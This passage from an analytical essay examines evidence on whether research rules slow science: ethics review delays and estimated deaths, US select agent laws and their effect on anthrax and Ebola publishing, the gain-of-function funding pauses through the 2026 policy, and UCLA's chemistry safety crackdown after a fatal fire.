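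However, hospitals had chosen whether to join, and the ones that joined may have been quicker anyway. Figures in Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials* show how serious this problem can be. In one month of 2007, sites that used a local board took 157 days to get regulatory approval, while sites that used a central board took 44. The sites with central boards also settled their contracts in 28 days, compared with 121 at the other sites. Ethics boards don't negotiate contracts, so the sites with central boards were evidently faster at paperwork in general, and only part of the 113-day difference in approval times can be due to the board.

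Central review is not always quicker than local review. Among European hospitals that joined an observational study of brain injury, the median wait for approval was 50 days with purely local review, 98 days where one board's approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where hospitals needed further approvals after a central board had agreed. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals were in different countries with different rules and only ten had purely local review. But it suggests that a central board saves time only if it replaces the local ones.

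After the NIH rule took effect, the agency paid for a plan to evaluate it. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Evaluation Framework for the NIH Single IRB Policy* (2019) concluded that a definitive evaluation was infeasible. Some research networks had adopted a single board years earlier and other institutions had switched in preparation for the rule, so much of the comparison group for a difference-in-differences study had already changed before the rule took effect. The networks and institutions also recorded their review times in different ways.

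Later evidence is mixed. In one multi-site study that used a standard reliance agreement called SMART IRB, sites that accepted the central board got approval in 81 days on average, while the one site that kept its own board took 121. The sites using the central board enrolled their first patient after 126 days, compared with 149 at the other site. But the comparison is weak because it rests on one slow site, and the arrangement cost more than estimates for local review. *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start-Up Times* covers nine heart trials. The newer trials used central boards more often and got regulatory approval faster than the older ones, but sites still needed almost nine months to start up, partly because of contracts and changes to the protocol.

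Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, found that many of the expected benefits had not appeared, and that many investigators and research offices felt the single-IRB rule had shifted or even increased their work. Some of that work was signing reliance agreements. Hospitals in StrokeNet took a median of about 30 days to sign the network's agreement in 2014, and more than 100 days on average to sign its replacement in 2022 and 2023. Linke and colleagues blame the delay on out-of-date contact lists and a lack of urgency, since the old agreements had not yet expired and no trial was being held up.

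The dispute was still going on in July 2026. According to Pearce, the physician Min-Fu Tsan had argued that the single-board rule eliminated the delays caused by multiple boards. Pearce replied that the rule does not cover industry trials without federal money, and cited a large study in which central approval came a median of 216 days after the first planning call. That figure probably includes time the researchers spent preparing their application. Many hospitals still use their own boards where the rule does not apply. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (2023) describes an 85-site study in which about 40 percent of submissions still went through local review.

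A single board can probably save some sites several weeks. Whether the federal requirement has made studies start sooner overall remains unknown.

### Counting deaths from delay

When ethics review delays a trial by two or three months, patients wait longer for the result. In 2007, an Australian team led by David Christie used a simple calculation to attribute 60 cancer deaths a year in Australia to such delays. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 percent a year, which the team took to mean 360 lives saved. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months, so the team counted a sixth of those 360 lives as lost to the delay. The estimate assumes that every improvement in survival comes from research and that Australian committees delay all of that research, although much of it happens abroad.

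In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a more careful method and applied it to ISIS-2, a trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,200 heart attack patients between 1985 and 1987. British doctors could enrol a patient after just mentioning that the treatment was part of research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled 177 patients a month and the United States 12. If the United States had matched the British figure, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.

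The calculation starts with the deaths that the treatment could avert in a year:

- American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987, and about 31 percent were suitable for the treatment, which makes 235,600.
- The treatment lowered the risk of death by about 5.55 percentage points.
- After the trial, the share of suitable patients who received it rose by about 75 percentage points.

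235,600 × 0.0555 × 0.75 ≈ 9,807 deaths averted per year

9,807 × 8/12 ≈ 6,538 deaths from the delay

The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. Rory Collins, a leader of ISIS-2, preferred an estimate of six months. The trial would have finished 20 months sooner if American doctors had enrolled as many patients per head of population as British doctors did. Whitney and Schneider also gave ranges for the other two inputs, and combining the extremes produces widely different results.

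| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in months | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Fall in risk of death, in percentage points | 4.5 | 5.55 | 6.6 |
| Rise in use of the treatment, in percentage points | 68 | 75 | 79 |
| Deaths from the delay | about 3,600 | about 6,500 | about 20,500 |

Even the low figure is alarming, but it assumes that the consent rules caused the whole difference in enrolment. Whitney and Schneider admit that they cannot prove how much of the delay the rules caused. American cardiologists may also have been less interested in the trial or busy with others. Hunter adds that the eight months came from asking patients for informed consent rather than from waiting for a board, and that researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a law requires it. This is a good objection to the headline number, but it does not justify all of the delay. A heart attack patient can give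 meaningful consent without reading 1,750 words, and a shorter form might have reduced the delay.

ISIS-2 was also an exceptional trial. It found a large benefit for a very common and deadly condition. Many trials find no benefit, and Hunter points out that delaying those causes no deaths. (The exception is a trial that exposes a harmful treatment already in use, since patients go on receiving it until the result arrives.) As a rough example of an ordinary case, using invented figures, suppose that one trial in 20 finds a treatment that averts 600 deaths a year, and that the other 19 change nothing. A two-month delay then causes 600 × 2/12 × 1/20, or five deaths per trial on average. The ISIS-2 estimate can therefore shrink by a factor of a thousand and still exceed the number of participants that most trials put at risk of dying.

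Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research stays about the same and presumably saves about as many lives. He is probably right about the amount of research. But a team can finish four trials every year and still finish each one three months later than it could have, and patients who fall ill in those three months miss the treatment. Work done during the wait makes up for this only to the extent that it makes later results arrive sooner. It cannot do much when the slow part of a trial is recruiting patients and following them for years, or when a new disease makes one particular trial urgent.

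### The Michigan checklist

The best-known case against ethics review concerns a checklist. Doctors in intensive care often put a thin tube, called a central line, into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University worked with Michigan hospitals to make sure staff followed five known precautions: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines the patient no longer needed.

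Pronovost and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. Across 103 intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

The review board at Johns Hopkins had judged the project exempt from full review. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections investigated and decided in 2007 that the project was research on people, so the board should have reviewed it properly and considered whether patients and staff had to consent. Johns Hopkins halted the work in Michigan and its plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande criticised the decision sharply in the *New York Times* that December. In February 2008 the office announced that the Michigan work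 could go on, because the hospitals were by then using the checklist only to improve care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review without needing patients' consent. The programme later spread to most US states.

Any hospital could have introduced the same checklist without asking a board. The project came under the research rules because its researchers planned to measure the results systematically and publish them. In this case, the rules discouraged testing whether a practice worked but let hospitals adopt it untested.

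The halt lasted only a few months, and the infections it caused are hard to estimate. Delaying the programme for 100,000 days of central-line use would cause about 630 infections if the programme was responsible for the whole fall in Michigan, but the study had no comparison group to test that. When English hospitals ran a similar programme, Matching Michigan, infections fell by about 60 percent, but its evaluators could not distinguish the programme's effect from an improvement already under way across the health service. The Michigan case is also weak evidence about ordinary board review, because the local board had let the project through and the federal office caused the delay by overruling it. Fear of being overruled may well have made other boards more cautious, though.

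Whitney came to a similar diagnosis in a later book, which blames regulators, lawyers and hospital administrators more than board members. According to a review by Astral Codex Ten, the book estimates that the stricter system in place since the 1990s has prevented fewer than ten deaths per decade and has caused tens of thousands of deaths by blocking studies. The second estimate has all the same problems as the ISIS-2 estimate, and it is unclear how anyone could establish the first.

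### What boards prevent

Laura Abbott and Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the NIH, published a systematic review in 2011 of the empirical research on US ethics review boards. They found studies of how boards were organised, how long reviews took and how much boards disagreed. Grady told CenterWatch, in *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, that about 45 studies had been done over 20 to 30 years and that none had tried to measure how well boards protected people.

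Later work has not filled the gap. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, screened 4,234 titles and abstracts and included 198 articles on ethics review in various countries. They noted that researchers had no agreed criteria for judging ethics review. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office was still urging federal agencies to work out how to measure whether boards protect participants.

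Without such a measure, researchers have looked at what boards discuss. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which the sociologist Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent of reviews did not address ways to reduce the risk. These are odd priorities for a body meant to prevent harm, though some members may have weighed the risks privately and seen nothing to discuss.

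Hunter, who defends ethics review, concedes that the best evidence for it is indirect. Committees' decision letters show the problems they caught, most of them fairly minor. It is also hard to tell whether a committee was right. In one international study he describes, the New Zealand committee raised far more objections than the others. The researchers thought it overzealous, but it may have been the only one to notice a real risk.

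A board can also prevent harm without leaving any record, because researchers who expect a review may drop a dangerous idea or write a safer protocol. The lack of a second Tuskegee since 1974 fits this explanation, but it could also be due to changes in the courts, in journalism and in doctors' own views of consent over the same years. Boards have missed serious dangers too, as in the gene therapy trial that killed the teenager Jesse Gelsinger in 1999.

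Defenders also argue that research depends on public trust, and that one abuse can cause more deaths than years of delay. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker tested part of this in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), which compared older Black men with other groups before and after the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972. Relative to the other groups, older Black men became more distrustful of medicine, saw doctors less and died sooner after the disclosure, and these differences grew more among those who lived closer to Tuskegee. The estimates imply that older Black men's life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to a year and a half. If this is right, the scandal harmed many men who were never in the study, and may have led to more deaths than are attributed to the ISIS-2 delay.

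The evidence on recruitment gives less support to defenders of ethics review. David Wendler and colleagues (2006) gathered 20 health studies that had invited more than 70,000 people, and found only small differences between ethnic groups in willingness to take part. Neither result shows that review boards create trust. Most patients have probably never heard of them, and other measures, such as inspections during a trial or heavy penalties for lying to participants, could prevent a scandal.

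Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement. Whitney and Schneider add up deaths, and because future patients vastly outnumber research participants, even a short delay counts heavily in their total. Many defenders of review boards think that deceiving or endangering a participant is wrong even if it benefits others, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five. On that view, boards can be worth having even if they cause more deaths than they prevent, though this does not justify having 43 boards argue over one consent form.

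### Effects on medical research

Economists probably cannot measure how much research the boards prevent, because nearly every US university and hospital has had one for decades and no comparison group remains. Whitney and Schneider cite estimates that compliance can take as much as 15 percent of a research budget. Even then, a fixed grant would pay for at least 85 percent as much research as it would without review. The typical loss is probably much smaller, since many studies are exempt or get expedited review, and researchers would have to write a protocol anyway.

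Ethics boards have probably had more effect on the direction of research. Strict consent rules restrict emergency medicine most, because unconscious patients cannot consent. The US government created an exception for such studies in 1996, but with so many conditions that researchers complained it was hardly usable. Graham Nichol and colleagues found in 2004 that American trials on cardiac arrest had declined over the preceding decade, both in number and as a share of the world's trials. Before the single-board rule, ethics review also burdened multi-site studies, which gave researchers a reason to prefer one large hospital to forty small clinics.

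Boards often ask researchers to change a study's design, but there is no good evidence on whether the changes make results more reliable. Consent rules can make results less reliable. When a Canadian stroke registry had to obtain consent from each patient, it enrolled only 39 percent of those eligible in its first phase and 51 percent in its second. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.9 percent of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of those who were not enrolled. Many of the sickest patients had died or left before a nurse could ask them, so the registry made stroke look much less deadly than it was.

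## Did rules on dangerous pathogens shrink the research?

Laws on dangerous pathogens are easier to study than ethics review because they cover only some germs. Since 2001 the United States has restricted who may keep anthrax, Ebola and several dozen other pathogens and toxins, and a 2010 study compared research on two of them with research on an unregulated germ. The government has also twice stopped funding experiments that might make germs more dangerous, but nobody appears to have measured how much research those halts prevented.

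### What the laws demanded of a laboratory

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a US germ collection. No law stopped him from owning them, and prosecutors charged him with fraud for faking a laboratory's letterhead. Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who co-chaired the committee that designed the response, describes it in *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). A 1996 law created a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could do most harm to the public, and laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving any of them.

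Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium, but the CDC knew only about those that had sent or received it since 1997. Congress then tightened the law twice. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason. It also barred some groups from any access to select agents. These groups included people convicted of a serious crime, users of illegal drugs and most nationals of countries that the US government lists as supporting terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register the agents they kept, as well as those they shipped.

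A laboratory that wants to study anthrax must register, decide who has a legitimate need to handle it, and send those people's names and fingerprints to the government for a security check. A new doctoral student cannot handle the bacteria until cleared. The laboratory must also lock up and log its stocks, write security and emergency plans, train its staff, report any loss or release, and let inspectors in. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that government agencies that hold select agents, such as the Department of Defense, added stricter programmes. At the end of 2012 the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

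It is hard to say how much these rules improved safety. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked with the bacterium at an army laboratory for years. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him. He would probably have passed a check for criminals and foreign nationals. The duty to report accidents has had a clearer benefit, because it produced the first national count of such incidents. Laboratories filed 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010, which included 11 infections among staff and no deaths. The count later became evidence in the dispute over riskier experiments.

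### More papers, more newcomers and more departures

Many microbiologists expected the laws to drive people out of the field. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the rules could hinder work on vaccines and drugs and so leave the country more exposed to attacks and natural epidemics.

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues looked for such damage in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected the scientific literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and compared it with the literature on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes infections in hospitals and is not a select agent. For each germ they counted papers, authors and first-time authors by year, and mapped which organisations published together. If the laws had damaged the field, these numbers should have dropped for anthrax and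 Ebola after 2002.

Scientists published more papers on both select agents, more people wrote them, and newcomers arrived faster than before. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. Institutions with approved laboratories did not become gatekeepers through whom everyone else had to work, although the team had thought a few might.

After 2002, Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues but fewer anthrax papers. The drop in anthrax papers occurred only among studies that did not require anyone to possess live, virulent bacteria. The laws burdened those studies least, so paperwork is an unlikely explanation. American laboratories may have dropped some foreign partners out of caution, or the partners may have ended the collaborations for their own reasons.

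The study did find two bad signs. One was that turnover rose among authors who wrote about select agents but not among those who wrote about *Klebsiella*. Security checks and inspections may have worn people out. But a sudden supply of grants also attracts scientists who try a subject for one project and then return to their earlier work, and *Klebsiella* research had no comparable supply.

### The price of a paper

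The other bad sign was that research became more expensive. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman said that each million dollars of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only three afterwards. The figure for Ebola fell from 14 to six. It also fell for the unregulated *Klebsiella*, from 26 to 17, so something other than the laws was making research more expensive.

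| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost of a paper before | Cost of a paper after | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

To remove the general rise in costs, one can divide by the figure for *Klebsiella*:

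- Anthrax: 5.67 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 3.7
- Ebola: 2.33 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 1.5

This is a difference-in-differences calculation that uses ratios instead of subtraction. It assumes that without the laws, the cost of a paper would have risen by the same factor for all three germs. Because the "three" for anthrax is rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 papers, which would put the anthrax ratio between about 3.2 and 4.4.

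The assumption is doubtful, mainly because NIH spending on biodefence research rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the middle of the decade. The best-prepared laboratories already had grants, so the new money went partly to teams that were still learning how to work with the pathogens.

Some of the funding also paid for buildings. In a hypothetical case, annual funding for research on a germ rises from $10 million to $100 million, while output rises from 170 papers to 300. Papers per million dollars fall from 17 to three, as they did for anthrax. But if half of the new budget pays for laboratories, the other $50 million produces six papers per million, and the research cost per paper has risen to 2.8 times its old level, rather than 5.7 times. Some of the new laboratories were also slow to open. Boston University won federal money in 2003 for a building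 that included laboratories of the highest containment level. Lawsuits and safety reviews followed, and scientists began work at that level only in 2018.

Research on the regulated pathogens also changed in ways that *Klebsiella* research did not. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and treatments it could stockpile, and product development yields fewer papers per dollar than basic science. Developers cannot ethically infect volunteers with anthrax to test a drug, so in 2002 the FDA began to accept animal studies as proof of effectiveness for such products. Those studies often need monkeys and a secure laboratory, which makes them very expensive.

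The anthrax ratio of 3.7 is therefore probably far too high as an estimate of the laws' effect. The Ebola ratio of 1.5 may be too high as well, but the rules must have raised costs somewhat, since staff who fill in inventories and escort inspectors have less time for experiments. If the laws alone had made each Ebola paper 1.5 times as expensive, a fixed budget would have funded a third fewer papers. Congress provided enough money to hide any such loss, but even a modest rise in costs can matter once a boom ends.

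The money also changed the direction of research more visibly than the rules did. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the NIH's director that biodefence was displacing research on germs that make more people ill. They counted 33 grants on a handful of potential bioweapon bacteria between 1996 and 2000, and 497 between 2001 and January 2005. Grants on other disease-causing bacteria had fallen by 27 percent. NIH leaders replied that the biodefence money was new and had not come out of other programmes. Both claims can be true if scientists who would have applied to study ordinary infections applied for the new grants instead.

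### From a voluntary halt to a funding pause

The select agent laws regulate who may hold dangerous pathogens but leave most decisions about experiments to scientists. The later dispute concerns gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of these experiments are harmless, but the disputed ones could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

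In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread between people. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, then changed its mind in March 2012.

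On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In January 2013 they ended it in countries that had settled their rules, while scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for new funding criteria.

The two leading teams had already finished their most important studies when the moratorium began. Both papers came out during the moratorium, so a count of publications for 2012 would have shown H5N1 transmission research at its most prominent after the researchers had stopped doing it.

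The next halt came from the government. In the summer of 2014 the CDC disclosed that staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The White House also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such experiments.

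The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH's director. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH later exempted ten of the projects, five on flu and five on MERS, which left 11 stopped. In a field this small, the number of exemptions matters as much as the wording of the pause. Reporting only the initial 21 would make the lasting effect look nearly twice as large.

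The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review system. If a funder thought a proposal was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it had to send the proposal to a department committee, which weighed the risks and benefits before any money went out. The NIH sent the committee only three projects in the first five years or so. Supporters could say that truly dangerous work is rare. Critics suspected that the NIH, which wanted to fund research, was sending too little of it for review. The covid pandemic strengthened that suspicion, because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan where the NIH had supported coronavirus research.

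### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

The Biden administration published a broader review policy in May 2024. It still left funding agencies such as the NIH to decide which experiments needed the toughest scrutiny, according to Reason (2025), and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research and told existing grant holders to look for it in their own projects.

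The agency then paused 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with drugs. The pause also affected some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

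The replacement policy came more than ten months late. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the NIH announced it on 28 July. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus, but the new policy covers any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also have "significant negative societal consequences":

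- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

The ban includes "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which nobody has yet made. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

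Research that might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research and can still get funding after a longer review. Before applying, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a safety plan, which must show how the scientist will avoid doing anything in the banned category. A single national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation.

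A scientist who finds that a project may have become restricted research must stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare their work harmless, so even a laboratory that never studies anything dangerous will have to keep records to prove it.

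The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain all this to research institutions, though another passage allows 180 days, until January 2027. In line with the earlier deadline, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected start of the policy. The latest notice in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, is dated 16 November and still told researchers to watch for guidance. No agency appears to have begun applying the full policy since then.

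NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the agency will lift the old halt on paused grants only once the guidance is published and the review body exists. Some of these projects had therefore waited well over a year, longer than the whole 2012 moratorium, without a procedure for judging them.

### Where ordinary research ends

The tuberculosis projects show how easily a definition can include research it wasn't meant to cover. Bacteria often become resistant to drugs in patients, and scientists developing new drugs need to know how. Such research can meet the third condition on the list without making a pandemic more likely. The phrase "significant negative societal consequences" is supposed to exempt it, but two sensible reviewers could disagree about what that phrase covers.

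In 2023 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to map gain-of-function research worldwide, using machine learning and expert readers to sort through about 7,000 papers. Their report, *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, found that projects often combine gain-of-function research with loss-of-function research, which weakens or removes a property of an organism. Both kinds have contributed to vaccines, genetics and gene therapy. Only some of the studies use pathogens that could spread widely among people.

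Manufacturers grow the virus for many flu vaccines in chicken eggs, so they need strains that grow well there. Such a strain has gained a function, but it may be less able to infect people than the virus it came from. Whether a change is dangerous depends on the organism, the property and the host, and scientists sometimes find out only from the result of the experiment.

Sorting is harder still because dangerous work is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 out of 7,000 studies are dangerous, and that a reviewer correctly flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The reviewer flags 63 dangerous studies and about 347 harmless ones, so roughly 85 percent of the flagged studies are harmless. Any screen for something rare has this problem unless it makes very few mistakes. A second check can clear most of the harmless studies, which is a good argument for the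 review body, and also for not leaving projects paused for a year while the government sets that body up.

A list of named viruses, like the one in the 2014 pause, is easier to apply because a scientist can look up whether a project is on it, but it misses any pathogen that nobody thought to list. The 2026 policy uses a "risk-based approach" to fix this, which creates more uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty comes from poor drafting. For example, the policy allows potentially dangerous research after review, but its definition of the required safety plan states that it is "not a plan on how to allow for" such research.

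Complaints about the wording have come from both sides of the older dispute. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. His criticism carries some weight because he has long wanted tighter control of these experiments. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further, calling the policy an attempt to chill all research related to infectious disease. But *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products.

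### Pandemic risk against preparedness

Lipsitch's support for restrictions rests partly on a calculation that he published with Thomas Inglesby in 2014. They used the accident reports that the select agent laws had made compulsory. Staff had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest containment level, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. For a dangerous flu strain that spreads easily, they assumed a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain:

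0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent

A single laboratory would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1 to 10 percent chance of starting one. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, each laboratory-year of this work would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average.

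Fouchier answered that these accident rates came from other laboratories and other germs, and did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra safeguards and vaccinated staff. He calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is over three million times rarer than the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby. His figure is very hard to believe, since it allows almost no chance that a safeguard would fail in a way he had not foreseen. Their estimate also has a weakness, because it draws on only four infections, and most select agents are not flu viruses.

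Fouchier and Kawaoka defended the experiments by arguing that if scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, health officials can watch for them in wild viruses and start on vaccines sooner. Lipsitch and other critics replied that officials test too few bird viruses, too slowly, for this to give much warning. The same mutation can also have different effects in another strain. The critics wanted the money to go to safer studies that they considered more useful.

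Coronavirus research gives the virologists a better example. The 2014 pause covered the work of Ralph Baric at the University of North Carolina, who needed a version of MERS that would make mice ill so he could test treatments. MERS has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. The NIH exempted this kind of work, and in 2020 Baric and colleagues reported that the drug remdesivir protected mice from MERS. A stricter pause would have delayed that result. But the exemption shows that officials could tell some useful work from the rest, and the success of a MERS project is little evidence of what the 11 stopped projects would have found.

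The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, fears that the 2026 policy will be harsher. It warned in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that shutting down the research the policy describes would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, training that halved the infection rate would halve the danger, a worthwhile gain, but the risk would still be one in 2,000 per laboratory-year at the upper end. People who accept that estimate will want some experiments stopped altogether, though Fouchier's estimate would make even the training seem unnecessary.

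### The missing count of papers

No published study seems to have compared research output before and after the 2012 moratorium, the 2014 pause or the halt that began in 2025. Claims that these measures crippled virology, or did it no harm, rest on individual cases and virologists' own accounts. Some virologists report avoiding work that the rules permit.

The 2014 pause would hardly show up in an ordinary count of papers. If each of the 11 stopped projects would have produced three papers a year, the loss would be 33 papers a year. Scientists publish several thousand papers a year on influenza alone, so the loss is less than 1 percent of that total and smaller than the usual change from one year to the next. However, the pause may have stopped most of the work in the few laboratories that study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its main effect was probably to redirect research. Staff on a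 stopped project could often turn to a permitted question, which would leave the number of papers about the same, although some laboratories may have lost people they could not replace.

The 2025 halt should be easier to study. It stopped about 20 tuberculosis projects while many others continued at similar institutions, which gives economists a comparison group. They would have to account for how officials chose the paused projects, since ambitious projects may be more likely both to attract attention and to produce important papers. They would also have to separate the effects of the halt from those of other NIH changes in the same period, such as new limits on foreign collaboration. Because papers lag behind experiments, any gap in tuberculosis research would only now be starting to show.

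## Do stricter laboratory safety rules lower output?

New biodefence funding masked much of the harm the pathogen laws did to research. Chemistry at the University of California allows a clearer test, because the university tightened its safety rules sharply after a death. The rules hardly affect some of its chemists, who work only with theory and computers and so can serve as a comparison group.

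### The fire and the prosecution

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a research assistant at the university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA), was using a syringe to move tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air. The plunger came out of the barrel and the liquid burst into flames. Sangji was not wearing a lab coat, and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She died of her burns 18 days later.

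California's workplace safety agency concluded that Sangji had not received adequate training. It also found that UCLA's safety office knew that staff in nearly all laboratories routinely went without protective equipment. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) reports that after the fire, inspectors found eleven laboratories in the chemistry department where cabinets for chemicals that react with water stood directly under the emergency showers. Nobody had corrected this for over a decade.

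In December 2011 prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory, with wilfully violating safety regulations. No professor had faced criminal charges over laboratory safety before, and Harran risked up to four and a half years in prison. The university settled in July 2012 by accepting responsibility and promising stricter practices on all its campuses. Harran settled in 2014, agreeing to 800 hours of community service, a $10,000 payment to a burn centre and five years of teaching chemistry to inner-city high school graduates.

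UCLA increased safety checks and training without waiting for the courts. It carried out about 1,100 safety inspections in 2008, 2,000 in 2009 and 4,500 in 2012. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, counting a person once for each class. Many of the inspections were return visits, because at least 85 percent of laboratories had a fault that inspectors had to recheck after 30 days. Researchers also had to write a procedure for each hazardous chemical they used, and some threw chemicals away to avoid the paperwork.

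Inspectors making unannounced visits found about seven lab coat violations per 100 research groups in 2010 and fewer than one by 2012. But Gibson and Wayne helped to run the programme they were assessing, and Gibson and colleagues concede that nobody had yet established its effect on accidents.

### Wet labs and dry labs

Galasso and colleagues followed 592 of the university's chemistry labs from 2004 to 2017, excluding Harran's. Doctoral students in chemistry sorted them into 512 "wet" labs, which handle chemicals or biological materials, and 80 "dry" labs, which do theory and computation. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the fire, so the researchers used the dry labs as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences calculation.

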